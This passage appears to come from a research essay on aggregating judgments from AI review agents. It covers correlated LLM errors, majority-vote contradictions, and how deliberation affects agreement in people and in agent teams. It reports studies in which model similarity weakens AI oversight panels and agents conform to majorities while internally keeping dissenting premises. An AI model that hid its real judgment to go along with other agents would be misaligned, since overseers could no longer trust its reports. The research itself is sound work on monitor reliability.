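Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong option. For 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average over pairs of models was 60 percent. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

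When two language models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong option if they share a developer or a base architecture. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimated from a regression that two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option on about 74 percent of the questions both got wrong, compared with 60 percent for two models of average accuracy. Some pairs made almost identical errors for no known reason. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues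 knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, and κ is zero when models agree no more than that. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. κ was higher among more accurate models. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching architectures may not be enough to reverse it.

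These models are old, but the October 2026 benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows the same pattern. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

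Such figures don't carry over directly to a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same. But a ballot on both a and b has four possible answers. If the code has a flaw that an attacker can reach, YY is right and YN, NY and NN are wrong. A three-agent team then contradicts itself only if one agent is right and the other two make different mistakes, one voting YN and the other NY.

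The earlier agents judge each premise correctly 90 percent of the time. If they are independent, two agents who are both wrong cast the same wrong ballot about 45 percent of the time, and a team of three contradicts itself in 3.9 percent of votes. If they are wrong just as often and on the same occasions as before, but cast the same wrong ballot 60 percent of the time when two are wrong, the rate of contradictions falls to about 2.9 percent. If they do so 87 percent of the time, it falls to about 0.9 percent. Shared mistakes therefore make contradictions rarer, provided that models err on linked questions roughly as they do on multiple-choice tests.

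### What varies between copies of one model

Copies of one model can be even more alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an experiment that gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of nine multiple-choice problems 1,200 times, leaving out the paragraph that contained the answer and shuffling the three options each time. On three of the problems, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues also cite Wu and others (2024), who found that the code one model writes varies less than the code it learned from. Changing the prompt or the randomness settings did not solve this problem.

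The evidence is less clear for open-ended tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strong homogeneity both within and between models. For example, it found that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that four ways of analysing the answers contradict the two-cluster description. They also argue that the original test was too easy to pass because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Some homogeneity remained under a stricter comparison. Prompting reliably made the answers more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

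Alignment depends more on the pattern of variation than on the amount. When copies of a model receive the same prompt and answer without seeing one another's responses, their answers are independent draws from a single distribution, as in List's probability model. Suppose a model, asked repeatedly about one piece of code, votes YY 40 percent of the time, YN 30 percent and NY 30 percent. It accepts each premise 70 percent of the time but both only 40 percent.

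| Copies | Misaligned | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| 9 | 91.0% | 53.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 77.3% |

These agents are the same model with the same prompt, but their ballots still vary among the three troublesome combinations, and adding copies makes the problem worse. Similarity protects the team only if the model almost always gives the same ballot.

The best evidence on whether a model's varying answers usually fall along one line comes from preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analyses models' choices between pairs of options in several domains. No single ranking explained the choices, even allowing for noise. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

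The rankings in a mixture can still be aligned, because aligned members can hold different rankings. But aligned rankings never produce a majority cycle. So if a model usually prefers x to y, y to z and z to x because its answers come from a mixture of coherent rankings, those rankings cannot be aligned. A team made up only of copies of that model, each answering from one of the rankings, could then run into Condorcet's paradox. Judgments about code may behave differently from preferences, but this result is evidence against assuming that one model's answers differ only in degree.

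Two copies of a model may also disagree because they get the same question in different words. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices changed with the way researchers presented the options. The researchers limited each model's answer to a single token and recorded the scores it gave the alternatives. Nothing ensures that disagreements caused by wording fit the same ordering as differences in caution.

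Designers can also give each copy a persona. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), personas gave agents running on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, stable and distinguishable profiles. The designer chooses how the personas differ. Reviewers whose instructions differ only in how much evidence to demand before reporting a problem should vote much like the agents on the caution scale, apart from noise. A reviewer who looks for flaws and another who thinks about attackers can differ on each premise separately, so their team can easily cast YY, YN and NY. The panel described at the start mixes both designs, because its skeptic and advocate lean in opposite directions while its domain expert attends to something else.

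### Consistent verdicts without a shared dimension

A team of similar agents may reach consistent verdicts simply because more than half of its members cast the same ballot, which then wins on every question however the others vote. The earlier team with ballots YY, YY, YY, YN and NY is not aligned, and its two minority members disagree on both premises, yet its verdict is YY. Near-unanimous teams are consistent for this reason, regardless of how their few dissenters' ballots relate to one another.

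The block may also be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much independent information a panel carries with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with two effective votes have a φ of 0.4375. The panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

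A small model shows how this affects the review team. Both premises are true, and each of five agents judges each premise correctly 90 percent of the time. On each premise, all five share one answer with probability 0.4375 and otherwise answer independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4375, as on the nine-judge panel.

| Outcome | Independent agents | Agents that often share an answer |
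|---|---|---|
| Misaligned ballots | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Contradictory verdict | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Consistent verdict, wrong on a premise | 1.7% | 9.5% |

Sharing answers cuts contradictions by two thirds but makes consistent, mistaken verdicts more than five times as common. Without a contradiction, the team has no warning that its verdicts need another look, and in this example a vulnerable release goes ahead as a result.

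The table also shows how the kind of study described in the previous section could go wrong. A researcher who compared these agents with the chance baseline for independent members would find far fewer misaligned votes than expected, and might wrongly conclude that the agents share a dimension, even though nothing in the model puts them in any order. Shuffling each question's recorded answers among the members avoids this error because it preserves the vote totals, and therefore the agents' agreement, on each question.

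Majority voting can also strengthen a tendency its members share. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies AI judges that may decline to take a side when the evidence conflicts. On one dataset, a single judge took a side in 84.0 percent of such cases, and a majority of three judges did so in 88.7 percent. A second dataset showed no such difference. When the judges had an explicit verdict for conflicting evidence, almost half of the cases in which the panel wrongly took a side were ones where one judge had reported the conflict and was outvoted. A rule that blocks a verdict whenever any judge reports a conflict caught 89.3 percent of the conflicts, but its accuracy on clear cases was 67.0 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for a single judge.

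#### Mixed teams

Combining models from different companies may help a team avoid shared mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' figures suggest modest gains, because the effect of a shared developer was small compared with the similarity common to all models. Discussion may make such mixed teams more useful. In four studies reported in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite discussed questions. Discussion improved their collective judgment by more than combining their separate answers did, but the paper limits this conclusion to models from different families.

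Differences in training that make a team of models more accurate may also keep their preferences from lining up, since the models may notice different things and each such difference can add a dimension. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) gives an idea of how readily cycles appear when voters judge by different criteria. It uses benchmark results for language models on 57 subjects and treats six measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters. Each measure votes for whichever of two models does better on it and abstains if they are nearly level. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a majority cycle among three models.

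The search covered every trio of measures, and one cyclic trio was enough to give a subject a cycle, so the result does not show how likely a particular trio is to cycle. Measures such as running time are also not agents. But three agents instructed to care about accuracy, speed and brevity respectively would vote much as these measures rank the options, and a designer might well set up a team that way.

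### Whether discussion gives people a shared dimension

If members don't start out with a common dimension, they might find one by talking. The main evidence for this comes from nine Deliberative Polls that List and colleagues analysed. Participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues, such as how Texas should meet its demand for electricity and whether Australia should become a republic.

Before and after the discussions, they measured the share of participants whose rankings fitted one common order and the level of agreement on the best option. They calculated agreement by squaring the share of participants who put each option first and adding the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. The table groups the issues by how much public attention they had received before the poll and gives the average change in both figures for each group.

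| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Change in share fitting one order | Change in agreement on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 | −0.005 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 | +0.014 |
| All | 13 | +0.101 | −0.046 |

The clearest case is a poll in New Haven, where 132 people ranked four ways for towns to share property-tax revenue, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share of participants whose rankings fitted a common ordering of the options rose from 51.5 to 80.3 percent, even though agreement on the favourite barely changed, from 0.318 to 0.308.

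List and colleagues also tried to rule out some other explanations. The share of participants whose rankings fit one order rose by 0.147 on average among those who did well on factual questions afterwards, and by only 0.052 among the others. This counts against the explanation that participants copied the rankings of politicians they like, which would require little thought. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing. In each group, the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely in the period when that group was discussing it, so the briefing papers they received beforehand cannot explain much of it.

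The measure uses whichever order fits the most people, and that order changed between the two surveys on about eight of the 13 issues. List and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit shows a pattern in the rankings but does not show that the participants had the dimension in mind.

Agreement about the dimension doesn't guarantee single-peaked rankings either. Suppose three people agree that releasing software as it is, releasing it with a patch, and postponing it run from least to most cautious. One ranks them in that order. Another ranks the patch first and the unpatched release last. The third ranks postponing first and the patch last, because a hurried patch may introduce new flaws. Each ranking is reasonable, but the majority preferences form a cycle: the unpatched release beats the patch, the patch beats postponing, and postponing beats the unpatched release.

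In simulations by Rad and Roy, reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), rational discussion tended to bring rankings closer to a looser version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when participants strongly favoured their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences where there had been none, whether or not the participants had agreed on a dimension.

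Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of these results but objected that the model leaves out agreement on a dimension. Sahrani's simulated voters also exchange views on the candidates' policy positions, and give more weight to voters they trust. In this version, discussion reduced cycles and brought rankings closer to single-peaked. Sahrani calibrated the model on data from a deliberation experiment, America in One Room. The model fitted the observed changes of opinion better when trust depended on ego than when it depended on knowledge, so the best-informed participants were not necessarily the most persuasive.

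All of this evidence concerns rankings. A group that votes on linked propositions would need the same kind of evidence about its judgments, and the New Haven result is only a reason to look for it.

### Whether discussion does the same for agents

Agents tend to end up with the same answer after discussion, as Shu's panel did, whereas people in the Deliberative Polls agreed slightly less on their favourite options afterwards.

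Agents can converge in this way even when the options are meaningless. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment that started with groups of 50 agents, using models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each agent received one of two random letters as its opinion, and agents tended to adopt the letter that most of the others held. Their agreement therefore cannot reflect a shared understanding of any issue.

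In *The Social Laboratory*, agents debated real topics without being told to seek agreement, yet their final positions across 362 debates were very similar in meaning. The average similarity score was 0.892 after seven rounds, higher than after three. The arguments became less varied after the opening round. Every agent ran on the same small model from 2024, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in current models.

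Distinguishing these two kinds of convergence requires a measure of agreement as well as a test of alignment. Suppose five review agents start with the ballots YY, YY, YN, YN and NY, so that the team's majority judgments are inconsistent. If discussion brings everyone to YY, the ballots are aligned only because they are identical, and the agreement index, applied to whole ballots, rises from 0.36 to 1. If instead only the last agent switches, from NY to NN, the index stays at 0.36, but the ballots now fit one row and the team's verdict is YN. Only the second change resembles what happened in New Haven. Studies of agents so far report a great deal of the first kind of convergence.

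Agents that vote the same way may still disagree internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies agents that give up their own answer when all the others disagree with it. The researchers read the agents' internal states to see whether the premise behind the abandoned answer was still there. They found it in three of four models, and in all four when they hid or removed the agent's own earlier answer. Strengthening that premise inside the model restored the original answer only in the Qwen family, so the evidence that the hidden premise still influences behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

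In the review team, an agent may therefore be persuaded to change its vote on c while still representing b as false. If the team records only c after the discussion, it will see unanimity. If it asks about all three questions, the agent might change its answer on b as well, or it might go back to judging b false and cast an inconsistent ballot. The theorems on alignment assume that members are consistent, so a discussion that produces inconsistent ballots could undermine the guarantee even while it brings the agents closer together.

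Discussion can also leave a team agreeing on a conclusion that its evidence no longer supports. *The Deliberative Illusion* tested this on everyday moral cases in which a single model, given all the facts, reached the correct judgment. Groups of agents dropped some of the facts as they talked, which could change their final judgment.

The strength of these effects may depend on team size. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn the models' individual preferences. These effects did not grow in proportion to the number of agents. A study that found aligned ballots in teams of three would therefore be a poor guide to teams of nine, even with the same model and questions.
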